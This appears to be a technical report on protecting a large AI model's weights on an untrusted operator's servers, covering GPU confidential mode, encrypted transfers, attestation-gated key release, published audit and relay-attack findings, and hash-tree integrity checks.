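16 × 2²⁰ bytes ÷ 4 bytes = 4,194,304 reads.

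| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The error codes almost disappeared too, which makes it hard for an attacker to tell a hidden register from an address with no register.

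Some registers have to stay open because the operator still needs to manage the card. But NVIDIA doesn't publish what the 1,042 fields do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is dangerous. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain them. The scan also tested only reads, so a register that returned zero might still accept a write. The 99.78 per cent figure therefore measures how much the firewall hides, which may differ from how much control it takes away.

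Confidential mode also limits less direct ways of getting information from the GPU. Servers usually contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians administer the machine remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU gives this controller only basic health data in confidential mode. The GPU also disables the JTAG port, which engineers use for debugging, and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

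Developers need those counters to tune their programs, so NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue that a GPU in development mode starts already marked ready. Attestation fails on such a GPU, but an owner who skipped attestation could load the weights with the counters exposed.

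### The protected region of GPU memory

The firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory, called the compute protected region, and leaves a small part open for exchanging data.

The hardware also restricts how data leaves the protected region. Once a computing core has accessed that region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. The copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt it on the way out, and decrypt and check it on the way in. A faulty program on the GPU therefore can't write the weights to unprotected memory in plaintext.

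Software in the virtual machine can still use a copy engine, a permitted route, to send the weights back and then decrypt them with its own keys. The protected region therefore does not stop a faulty or malicious loader from leaking them.

### One block of weights on its way to the GPU

A single GPU's 50 GB share of version 7 of the example model consists of 25,000 blocks of 2 MB each. The GPU can't fetch these blocks directly, because the main processor keeps devices out of a confidential virtual machine's private memory. Each block has to pass through a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer) in memory that the virtual machine shares with the outside.

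1. The loader decrypts the block with the owner's key. The plaintext is now in the virtual machine's private memory, which the main processor encrypts.
2. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the block again, this time with a copy engine's key for traffic towards the GPU. It also computes a tag, a short check value that depends on the key and the ciphertext.
3. The software writes the ciphertext and the tag to the staging buffer, where the host can read and change them.
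4. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe.
5. The copy engine recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, the decrypted block goes into the protected region. If they differ, the transfer fails.
6. The computing cores read the plaintext block from the protected region every time the model runs.

Outputs return by the same route in reverse. Yin and Wang (2026) found that this indirect route causes most of the mode's slowdown on recent GPUs.

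### Counters against replay

The link uses AES-GCM, a standard encryption method, with 256-bit keys. The method turns the key K and a second number N, the initialization vector, into a stream of random-looking bits S(K, N). It then combines the stream with the plaintext P by exclusive-or, an operation that flips a bit of P wherever the stream has a 1:

C = P ⊕ S(K, N)

N must never repeat under the same key. If it did, two messages would use the same stream, and the host could cancel it out:

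C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

A host that already knew one of the blocks, perhaps because it came from a public model, could then compute the other.

Both ends therefore count their messages and change N with each one. The receiver relies on its own count and ignores any number that arrives with the message. Suppose the operator records message 500 and resends it when the copy engine expects message 501. The engine computes the tag with the N for message 501, so the result doesn't match the tag on the resent message and the transfer fails.

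NVIDIA says N is 96 bits long, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ values, far more than any server could use. Yet NVIDIA warns in its 2025 release notes that an H100 in the eight-GPU mode can run out of values, which crashes the application. The likely explanation is that only part of N is a message counter. Several channels share each copy engine's key but have separate counts, so another part of N probably has to identify the channel.

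The remedy is to replace the keys periodically. NVIDIA's software does this automatically in some modes, but as of August 2025 not in Hopper's eight-GPU mode or on Blackwell. In the eight-GPU mode, getting new keys required restarting the virtual machine. The weights contribute little to this problem because they cross the link once, while prompts and outputs cross it for as long as the service runs.

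The counters protect only the link, so the GPU would still accept version 6 if the loader sent it in the proper order.

### Wiping memory on release

Gu and colleagues found two mechanisms for clearing a GPU's memory so that one customer's weights do not pass to the next. When software frees memory during normal operation, the driver splits the area into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed command to overwrite each one with zeros. When the GPU leaves the virtual machine, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again. An operator who detaches the GPU mid-session and assigns it to another virtual machine should therefore find its memory empty.

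The first mechanism has a gap. SEC2 can check and decrypt messages but can't encrypt them, so it reports completion through an unprotected signal in shared memory. The host can read the wipe commands but can't alter them without breaking the signature. It can, however, forge the completion signal, which could presumably make the driver treat memory as clean before SEC2 has wiped it. Gu and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover data this way. The memory would still lie inside the protected region, so the host would need a further flaw to read it.

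NVIDIA seems to be working on how its driver protects wipe commands. An earlier version signed them with a general key. Later versions have two keys for these commands, including an encryption key that the driver does not yet use.

### Six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU

The block of weights crossed PCIe by only one of the six routes that Gu and colleagues identified. For each route, they checked what a hostile host could learn or change.

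| Path | What it carries | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Management commands and replies | Unencrypted headers reveal activity; altered pointers can reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Transfers through the system processor | Small pieces of driver data | Contents encrypted; timing distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Contents encrypted; a visible pointer shows when a fault occurs |
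| Unified virtual memory | Instructions for moving data between processor and GPU memory | The set-up channel's queue and signals are open, but its commands are signed |
| Memory wiping | Signed wipe commands | The host can read the commands and forge the completion signal |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs | Weights, prompts, program code and launch settings | Unknown, because the code is closed |

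The first path leaks the most. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the headers and the queue's pointers in plaintext. To find this plaintext, an attacker needs the table that lists the addresses of the shared pages. The table's first entry is its own address, so the attacker can find it by reading the first eight bytes of every 4,096-byte page and checking whether they match the page's address. Searching all 64 GB of the test machine's memory would take only about 17 million comparisons.

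With the table, the attacker can follow the commands as they pass. Some headers show that a command fills more than one slot in the queue, and from this the attacker can guess the type of command with high accuracy. The attacker can also change the pointers that mark the next slot. Gu and colleagues conclude that this could partly undermine the integrity of execution, because the GPU might run genuine commands in the wrong order or miss some of them. They don't report using it to take control of a GPU or extract data.

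On the second path, they timed 4,394 transfers over the life of a virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer can thus tell a large transfer from a small one, but can learn very little about a model from such a coarse signal.

On the unified-memory path, NVIDIA has built new protection on top of old software. The driver first opens one channel to SEC2 and places signed commands for it in unprotected memory. It uses that channel to set up 16 pairs of channels whose queues are inside the protected region, then sends all later work through them encrypted. The host can redirect the first channel to false commands, but SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid signature.

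None of the five paths that Gu and colleagues could inspect exposed weights or prompts, which travel on a sixth path. They intercepted that path's calls to OpenSSL, the encryption library that NVIDIA's software uses, and saw the software fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. This fits the account of the 2 MB block above, but the researchers call their description of the path "reasoned speculation". An owner therefore relies mainly on NVIDIA's assurances and on the hardware rules for the protected region for the encryption of the weights in transit.

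An owner with a test server could check part of this by loading a dummy model filled with a known pattern and searching the shared memory for that pattern in plaintext during loading. The result would hold only for the driver version tested. The study used drivers from NVIDIA's 550 and 570 series, and newer ones have come out since. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommend that it also encrypt the headers and pointers.

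### Links between GPUs

The example model needs eight GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The three latest generations protect this traffic very differently.

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic to the main processor, but NVIDIA left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Host software cannot access the switches in this mode, and attestation covers the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs. The remaining risk is that someone could tap the connections on the board.

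Such a person would mostly see data derived from users' prompts, because the weights reach each GPU over PCIe. The weights would be exposed, though, if a loader sent them to one GPU and that GPU copied them to the others. Intermediate results can also reveal weights. Someone who saw a layer's input X and output XW for enough different inputs could solve for the weight matrix W with linear algebra. How much a server exposes depends on how engineers divide the layers among the GPUs.

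Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed support for only one, so the feature reached customers later than that description suggests. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with the 590 driver. By July 2026, both the B200 and the B300 supported groups of up to eight with encrypted NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

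NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of "TEE-I/O", which would let a GPU that has passed attestation access the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link to the main processor. This would remove the staging buffer and the second round of encryption in software, and would probably expose fewer headers and pointers. But Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers under the 590 driver. Linux gained its first partial support for TEE-I/O in February 2026. The processor and any PCIe switch between it and the GPU must support it too. Owners should check the release notes for the driver they plan to run, because the white paper and product pages also describe features that the software doesn't yet offer.

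Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the links between them. The example model doesn't need that much hardware, but a model too large for eight GPUs would.

### Whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory

Data-centre GPUs keep weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. An H100 does not encrypt this memory, and the firewall controls who can reach the weights.

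Published accounts disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100 introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink. They cite no source and could not test the claim because no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. Jain and colleagues write that confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell controls access to HBM but leaves its contents in plaintext, because encrypting every memory access would be too slow. They haven't tested this on Blackwell either, and they describe NVLink as encrypted on both generations, which is wrong for Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

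NVIDIA's own documents suggest that data in HBM is plaintext. The 2025 release notes have separate entries for two Blackwell products, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a server card whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. The RTX PRO 6000 entry states that traffic between the GPU and its external memory is encrypted. The B200 entry describes the same confidential mode in nearly the same words but omits that statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur present NVLink encryption as an improvement in Blackwell but do not list HBM encryption as one. They mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but only in passing, in a paragraph about denial of service.

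Encrypting HBM would also take more work than encrypting NVLink, because a Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack moves about 8 terabytes a second to and from its HBM, compared with 1.8 over NVLink, according to VentureBeat. Speed tests can't show whether HBM is encrypted. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 in confidential mode at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, but dedicated circuits might encrypt memory without slowing it down.

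The B200's HBM is therefore probably unencrypted, although NVIDIA doesn't say so outright in these documents. For Rubin, NVIDIA says the system "protects" GPU memory, which could mean encryption or only access control.

| Hardware | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Probably unencrypted |
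| Blackwell (RTX PRO 6000) | 1 GPU | None | Traffic to memory encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Inside the protected domain | "Protected", method not stated |

Encrypting the accelerator's memory would add little protection against an attacker who has only software. The hardware would decrypt the memory for any program with permission to read it, so the attacker has to defeat the firewall or break into the virtual machine with or without encryption. Encryption would help against someone who opens the package and probes the memory. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and they leave it out of their threat model, as NVIDIA does.

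The owner of the 400 GB model can't use the RTX PRO 6000, the card with documented memory encryption, because NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists it for single-GPU use only and the model doesn't fit on one card. On eight B200s, the safer assumption is that each GPU holds 50 GB of weights in plaintext.

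## Checking the machine before releasing the decryption keys

The server needs a 32-byte key to decrypt version 7's 400 GB of weights before the eight GPUs can run it. The owner's staff cannot inspect the server, so they have the key service check its attestation reports and send the key only if every check succeeds. Engineers call this attestation-gated key release.

### The order of the exchange

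Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for the exchange between a TEE and a key service. With GPU checks added, it runs like this for the example model:

1. The owner generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The owner wraps the data key with a second key, which stays in the key service. The encrypted weights and the wrapped key go onto the operator's disks.
3. The operator starts the confidential virtual machine that contains the loader, and the processor measures its starting contents.
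4. The loader asks the key service for a challenge, a random number that the service will accept only once.
5. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. It then requests an attestation report from the processor, covering the challenge and a hash of the temporary public key, and a report covering the challenge from each GPU.
6. The loader sends the key service all nine reports, the temporary public key and the wrapped data key.
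7. The key service checks the signatures, certificates, measurements, version numbers and challenge.
8. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
9. The loader recovers the data key with the temporary private key, which has never left the TEE, and starts decrypting the weights.

The model's size complicates the first step because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's usage limits. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, about 69 GB, with one initialization vector. The owner therefore has to split the 400 GB into pieces, each with its own vector. Pieces of 2 MB would require 200,000 vectors. The usual limit for randomly chosen vectors is 2³² per key, so one data key could encrypt the whole model about 21,000 times. Using a new data key for each version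 keeps the owner far below that limit.

The operator can keep a copy of the encrypted weights and record the reply in step 8. If someone later breaks the public-key method, perhaps with a quantum computer, the operator can use the recording to recover the data key and decrypt the weights. An owner who expects a model to stay valuable for many years should choose a method for the temporary keys that is designed to resist quantum computers.

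### What each check prevents

| Check | What it prevents | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Ordinary software imitating a TEE | The signature does not lead back to the manufacturer's root key |
| Revocation | Use of a key that the manufacturer no longer vouches for | A certificate appears on the revocation list |
| Challenge | Replay of an old report | The report contains a number from an earlier request |
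| Code measurement | A modified loader that copies the weights out | The hash is not on the owner's list |
| Firmware version | A genuine chip with a known, unpatched flaw | The version is below the owner's minimum |
| Mode flags | A TEE in debug mode, which the operator can monitor | The debug flag is on |
| GPU reports | A GPU outside confidential mode or with altered firmware | A report is missing or differs from NVIDIA's reference values |
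| Temporary public key | An operator who substitutes another key to receive the data key | The key's hash differs from the one in the report |

After any of these failures, the key service withholds the keys and the server can't decrypt the 400 GB it holds. A routine firmware update also changes the measurements, so an honest operator may be refused the keys until the owner approves the new values.

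Owners also have to delete old measurements from the list. Suppose they retire a loader because a flaw lets outsiders run their own code in it. If its measurement stays on the list, an attacker can start the old loader on genuine hardware, receive the key and then use the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is a TEE).

A key service can also perform a check incorrectly. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs language models on users' messages, provides several examples. Its servers combine AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100s. The user's phone acts as the key service by checking the server's attestation before sending any messages. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system for 12 weeks before its launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

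Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in how the phone checked firmware versions. The phone enforced a minimum version, but it read the version from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in. An attacker who had taken over old firmware could therefore report a newer version. AMD also puts the version in the certificate for the chip's signing key. Compromised firmware cannot forge that certificate, so Meta now checks the version there.

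The original reports also contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the phone. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone in every report.

According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Private Processing at first had no security checks on its GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the current design, in which the virtual machine checks the GPU while starting up. It compares the GPU's signed report with NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if they differ. The phone receives only the result of the processor's attestation and relies on the measured code to have checked the GPU. A model owner can use the same arrangement or have the key service read the GPU reports directly. Either way,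 the design also has to rule out a genuine report taken from a GPU in another machine.

Checking whether software has been revoked requires the correct time. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature on the list expires after 24 hours. A malicious host could try to make an old list look current by setting the clock back. Meta's virtual machines therefore get the time from an authenticated source when they start, then count forward with a processor counter that the hypervisor can't change. A key service on the owner's premises has its own clock, so the operator has less opportunity to interfere with it.

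The processor signs whatever public key the loader submits without checking how the loader generated it, so a valid signature does not show that the temporary private key is hard to guess. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors, whose random-number instruction could return values that were not random enough while reporting success. If a loader generated its temporary key from such values, an operator might be able to guess the private key and decrypt the reply in step 8. Mixing several sources of randomness reduces this risk.

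### Three places for the key service

| Place | Who else might get the keys | What the owner has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's cloud | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the owner's account | Very little, since some cloud key services can already check attestation |
| Owner's own machine | Anyone who breaks into that machine | A secure key service that validates attestation correctly |
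| Inside the TEE | Anyone who breaks the TEE | A key service that can cope with restarts |

The operator's cloud is the most convenient place to run the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this can fail, using an example in which an attacker has stolen the owner's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up the key that protects them. The key's access policy allows decryption only for an attested TEE, but an administrator can edit the policy. The attacker gives the stolen account access and has the key service decrypt the weights. Even perfect hardware would not have prevented the theft, because it doesn't involve the TEE or the GPUs.

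Another problem is that the cloud company's own software enforces the policy, so the company is technically able to bypass it. An owner who uses a TEE because they distrust the cloud company gains little by giving it the keys.

Running the key service on the owner's own machine keeps both the keys and the policy out of the operator's reach. However, the owner has to make the service reachable from the server over an outside network and write code that validates attestation reports. The WhatsApp findings suggest that even a capable team can easily make mistakes in that code. The server also has to verify that it has reached the real key service, since an attacker who can intercept the connection could impersonate it. The owner can enable this check by building the service's public key into the measured loader.

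Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, which describes the company's own product, includes a variant in which the key service runs in its own confidential virtual machine. This also protects the keys from administrators of the machine that hosts the service.

If the key service runs inside the same TEE as the model, the key never leaves the protected area, as RAND requires at SL4 and above. But some confidential virtual machines have neither persistent storage nor a way to regenerate the same secret after a restart. On those machines, the key service must run continuously and hold its keys in encrypted memory, so a power cut destroys them.

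The example owner distrusts the operator but does not need to meet SL4, so a key service on the owner's own premises is the best of the three choices. The cloud service makes sense for an owner who already trusts the cloud company and mainly fears other tenants, provided that very few people can edit the policy.

### Keeping the key service offline between loads

A server needs the data key only while it loads the weights. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the key service could stay offline by default, with the owner connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. If the example server restarts once a month and the owner connects the key service for an hour each time, an intruder can reach the key service for about 0.14 per cent of the month.

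Keeping the key service disconnected slows recovery. If the server crashes overnight, the model stays down until somebody connects the key service. A hospital that relies on the model may not accept that. It could run a second server that already has the weights in memory, though this doubles the hardware.

Keeping the key server offline between loads doesn't help against an attacker who waits for the next load, so the owner should also log every key release. If only one load is planned each month, a second request is easy to notice. On a service that restarts hundreds of virtual machines a day, the owner would need software to match each request to a planned start.

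### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement covers only what somebody chose to include in it. If the host can influence the loader through something that was left out, the hash stays the same and the key service releases the key to a machine that behaves differently from the one the owner approved.

Trail of Bits found that the virtual machine on WhatsApp's servers loaded a file of environment variables after the processor had measured the machine. Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names a library that the system loads into a program before the program's own libraries. A malicious insider at Meta could have set it to a hostile library that could log every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now limits the characters that variables may contain and rejects dangerous variables such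 as LD_PRELOAD.

Another gap involved the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. A hostile hypervisor could have listed a fake device with the right to read and write any part of memory, and the operating system would have granted it access. The attestation report would again have looked normal. Meta wrote a bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

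Flags can cause the same problem even when the report includes them. AMD's reports include a guest policy, a set of flags that control settings such as whether debugging is allowed. In the full audit, Trail of Bits found that the phone did not enforce all the protections available in this policy. A key service has to compare each flag with a required value, because the hardware will sign a report however the flags are set.

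Software that starts after the virtual machine launches is harder to check. Many companies run their programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs, and use Kubernetes to distribute them among machines. Confidential AI points out that the hardware measures a virtual machine at launch, before anyone knows which containers will run on it. Two different containers on one machine therefore produce the same measurement, and either could fetch the other's keys. The solution it describes identifies each workload by its code and its start-up options, and the key service releases a key only if both match. The options matter because an approved loader might have an option that saves a copy of its memory for troubleshooting.

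Meta uses a chain of checks to cover software that loads later. The processor's measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. That initial file system contains the hash of the main file system, where an agent verifies each container and adds the proof to the attestation. One signed report can therefore cover the whole system, as long as each stage checks the next.

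Trail of Bits recommends either measuring each input or treating it as hostile. It also recommends negative testing, which means deliberately feeding a system bad inputs. An owner could list everything the host supplies to the loader and alter one item at a time. If the key service still releases the key, the owner has to show that the altered item is harmless or fix the gap.

Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave reasons for each. Trail of Bits considers the problems implementation mistakes that other TEE systems probably share.

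### Connecting the measurement to source code

Even a complete measurement is only a hash, which the owner can use to confirm which program file the server is running, but not what that file does. People review source code, which a compiler then turns into the program. Someone who controls the build can add a function that sends the weights elsewhere without changing the reviewed source.

With a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds rarely achieve this because they include things like the build time or whichever library versions were current. If the operator builds the loader, the owner can build it again and compare hashes. Users can do the same to check that the owner hasn't added anything that leaks prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage has to be reproducible: compiling the program, packing it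 into a container and turning that into the final TEE image.

Where this isn't possible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or relying on a file that a third party has built and checked. Both are weaker, because comparing a large program with its source takes skill and can miss a small change, and using a third party's file means trusting that party instead.

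Reproducible builds can't expose a tampered compiler if the owner and the operator both download the same one, because they will produce identical tampered files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk reporting that build tools for an Intel TEE came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

Meta records the hash of each release in a log run by another company, Cloudflare, and phones refuse software that is missing from the log. This makes it hard for Meta to give one user a special version in secret. Eligible researchers can get the program files, though the models and system prompts stay private. However, Meta's builds are not fully reproducible, according to Trail of Bits, so researchers can't easily confirm that the files came from the source code they have read.

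### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

The key service and the server usually communicate over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In ordinary TLS, the server proves its identity with a certificate for its name. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the connection, and in some versions the report replaces the certificate. Users' prompts often travel over such connections too.

Replacing the certificate causes a problem that *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) calls diversion to a different server. The attestation report shows that a genuine TEE is running the right code but doesn't include the server's name. Usama and Peg (2026) note that an attacker can therefore redirect the client to a different data centre, where all the checks still succeed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that this is dangerous only if someone can physically attack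 the machine the client is redirected to.

A relay attack is different and more serious. The attacker sits between the client and a genuine TEE and has somehow obtained the TEE's temporary private key:

1. The client connects to the attacker and sends a fresh challenge.
2. The attacker passes the challenge to the TEE, which returns a genuine report covering the challenge and its public key.
3. The attacker gives this report to the client and uses the stolen private key to complete the connection.
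4. The client sends its data, encrypted with keys that it has just agreed with the attacker.

The signature, measurement and challenge are all correct, but the report describes one machine and the connection ends at another.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues examined systems that attest during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of binding a report to a connection. Four used a single value: the client's TLS random number, a separate attestation challenge, a value that TLS derives early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined the challenge with the early value, with the public key, or with both. None of the seven stopped relay attacks, even when the model already included a fix for diversion.

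They argue that the binding has to include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. They recommend attesting after the handshake finishes, when the report can cover a value derived from the connection's keys. Trail of Bits had suggested a similar method to Meta after its audit.

| Product | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI | Relay attacks in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2; two more critical flaws in August 2026 | New binding to the TLS session |
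| Privasys, a maker of TEE software | Seven security advisories in September 2026 | Moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's test implementation | Vulnerable to relay attacks | Archived in July 2026 |
| Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for confidential containers | Relay attacks before version 1.16.0 | Version 1.16.0 not listed as affected |
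| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues | Restricts which processors may serve users |

The version numbers for Cocos AI come from OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a commercial vulnerability database. Oina and Miladinovic say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, a post on their fix, that the new design ties the report to the individual TLS session. For old versions, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists ways to reduce the risk, such as updating firmware, but no complete workaround.

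Sardar and colleagues' September draft lists Contrast as still vulnerable. OffSeq's newer *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), published on 27 September, lists only versions before 1.16.0. Those versions accepted a valid report from any machine, so an attacker who could intercept the traffic needed to break only one TEE, which could be on a server in their own laboratory.

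Meta's October white paper still describes one of the seven methods that failed, which binds the report to a random number and a public key. Two features make an attack harder in practice. The server creates a new key pair for each request, so an attacker would have to extract the private key while the phone waits. Meta also publishes a list of authorised processors, which should exclude machines in an attacker's laboratory.

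People disagree about how much the findings matter. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They note that the Cocos AI flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, while the hardware attacks they compare it with scored 5.9 or less, or have no score. The company Anjuna replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells TEE software, but its description fits the results, since the recommended fix still relies on attestation. The severity scores don't settle the matter either, because a relay attack needs a private key from inside a TEE, and the attacker would usually have to get it through a hardware attack of the kind that scored lower.

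The nine-step exchange resists relay attacks fairly well. The key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so an attacker who only intercepts the connection can't read it. An attacker who has already stolen the temporary private key from the server's memory could probably steal the data key from the same memory a moment later. Systems that send prompts or keys over attested TLS without this extra layer of encryption need the stronger binding. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a way to add it without changing existing programs or their TLS libraries.

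The owner is more exposed to a compromised machine elsewhere, because the key service will accept any genuine processor with an approved measurement, including one that an attacker has opened up on a workbench. To prevent this, the owner can list the identity numbers of the processors and GPUs that may receive the key. But if a dishonest operator supplies those numbers, it could include a machine it has tampered with. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their machines, which helps only if the owner trusts the organisation. An owner who distrusts the operator should have a representative record the numbers in person at installation.

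### The Weight Custody Manifest

Owners have so far had to write their own release rules and key services. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for stating the conditions under which a machine may decrypt a model's weights. It consists of a preliminary specification, a Python software kit and 91 tests. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the standard is meant to let a customer run a model on its own machines while allowing only a serving program that the model's provider has approved to use the weights.

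*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange close to the nine steps above, with a "transport key" in place of the temporary public key. The builder can also withdraw access later, which prevents the next load. However, a server that already has the weights in memory can keep running them unless something else shuts it down.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, a comparison that reproducible builds make possible.

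The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the key service and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use artificial root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. A pass means that the program follows the rules when it receives evidence of the expected form. An owner still has to test the standard on the server that will hold the weights, with all eight GPUs attached, and try both a successful load and the failures in the table of checks.

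A common format could still save owners work and let outsiders review one set of rules instead of many private ones. But it can't detect reports forged with a stolen attestation key, because their signatures are valid.

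## Detecting altered, replaced and outdated models

After the key service releases the data key, the loader reads the model from a disk that the operator controls. The operator can change, move or restore the encrypted weights, the registry, the signatures and the copies of older versions stored there. The loader could therefore decrypt the wrong model even with the correct key and a genuine TEE.

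### A hash tree over 400 GB

The loader could compute a single hash of all 400 GB and compare it with the registry entry. This is slow because SHA-256 must process its input in order, so the work can't be split among processor cores. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1 GB per second on one core inside a confidential virtual machine, so hashing the example model would take nearly seven minutes. The result would also come only at the end, and a mismatch wouldn't show where the damage is.

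A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids both problems. The owner builds it before delivering the model:

1. Cut the encrypted weights into blocks of 4 MB, which gives 400 × 10⁹ ÷ (4 × 10⁶) = 100,000 blocks.
2. Hash each block. These hashes are the leaves of the tree, and they fill 100,000 × 32 bytes = 3.2 MB.
3. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 50,000 new hashes.
4. Repeat with the new hashes until only one is left, the root.

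This takes 17 rounds for 100,000 blocks, because 2¹⁶ is only 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The whole tree takes up about 6.4 MB and can be stored on the operator's disk beside the weights. The loader needs a trusted source only for the 32-byte root.

Suppose the operator changes one byte in block 70,000. The loader hashes the block and gets a different leaf. At each of the tree's 17 levels, it joins its current hash with the neighbouring hash stored on disk and hashes the pair. The 17 stored hashes, 544 bytes in all, are called the block's proof. Because the leaf is wrong, every hash above it is wrong too, so the final hash doesn't match the root and the loader rejects the block without decrypting it. The operator could also tamper with the stored hashes, but would have to find values that lead back to the correct root, which SHA-256 makes impractical.

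At a normal start the loader reads every block, so it can check them all without 100,000 separate proofs. It copies the 3.2 MB of leaves into protected memory, rebuilds the tree from them once, compares the root with the expected value, and checks each block against its leaf. Different cores can hash different blocks, so 16 cores would cut the seven minutes to about 25 seconds. Separate proofs are useful when the loader reads only a few blocks, such as when it replaces a damaged part.

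The owner should hash the encrypted blocks, not the plaintext. If the model is adapted from a public one, the operator could use plaintext hashes on the disk to identify which blocks the owner left unchanged.

### Swapped blocks and swapped models

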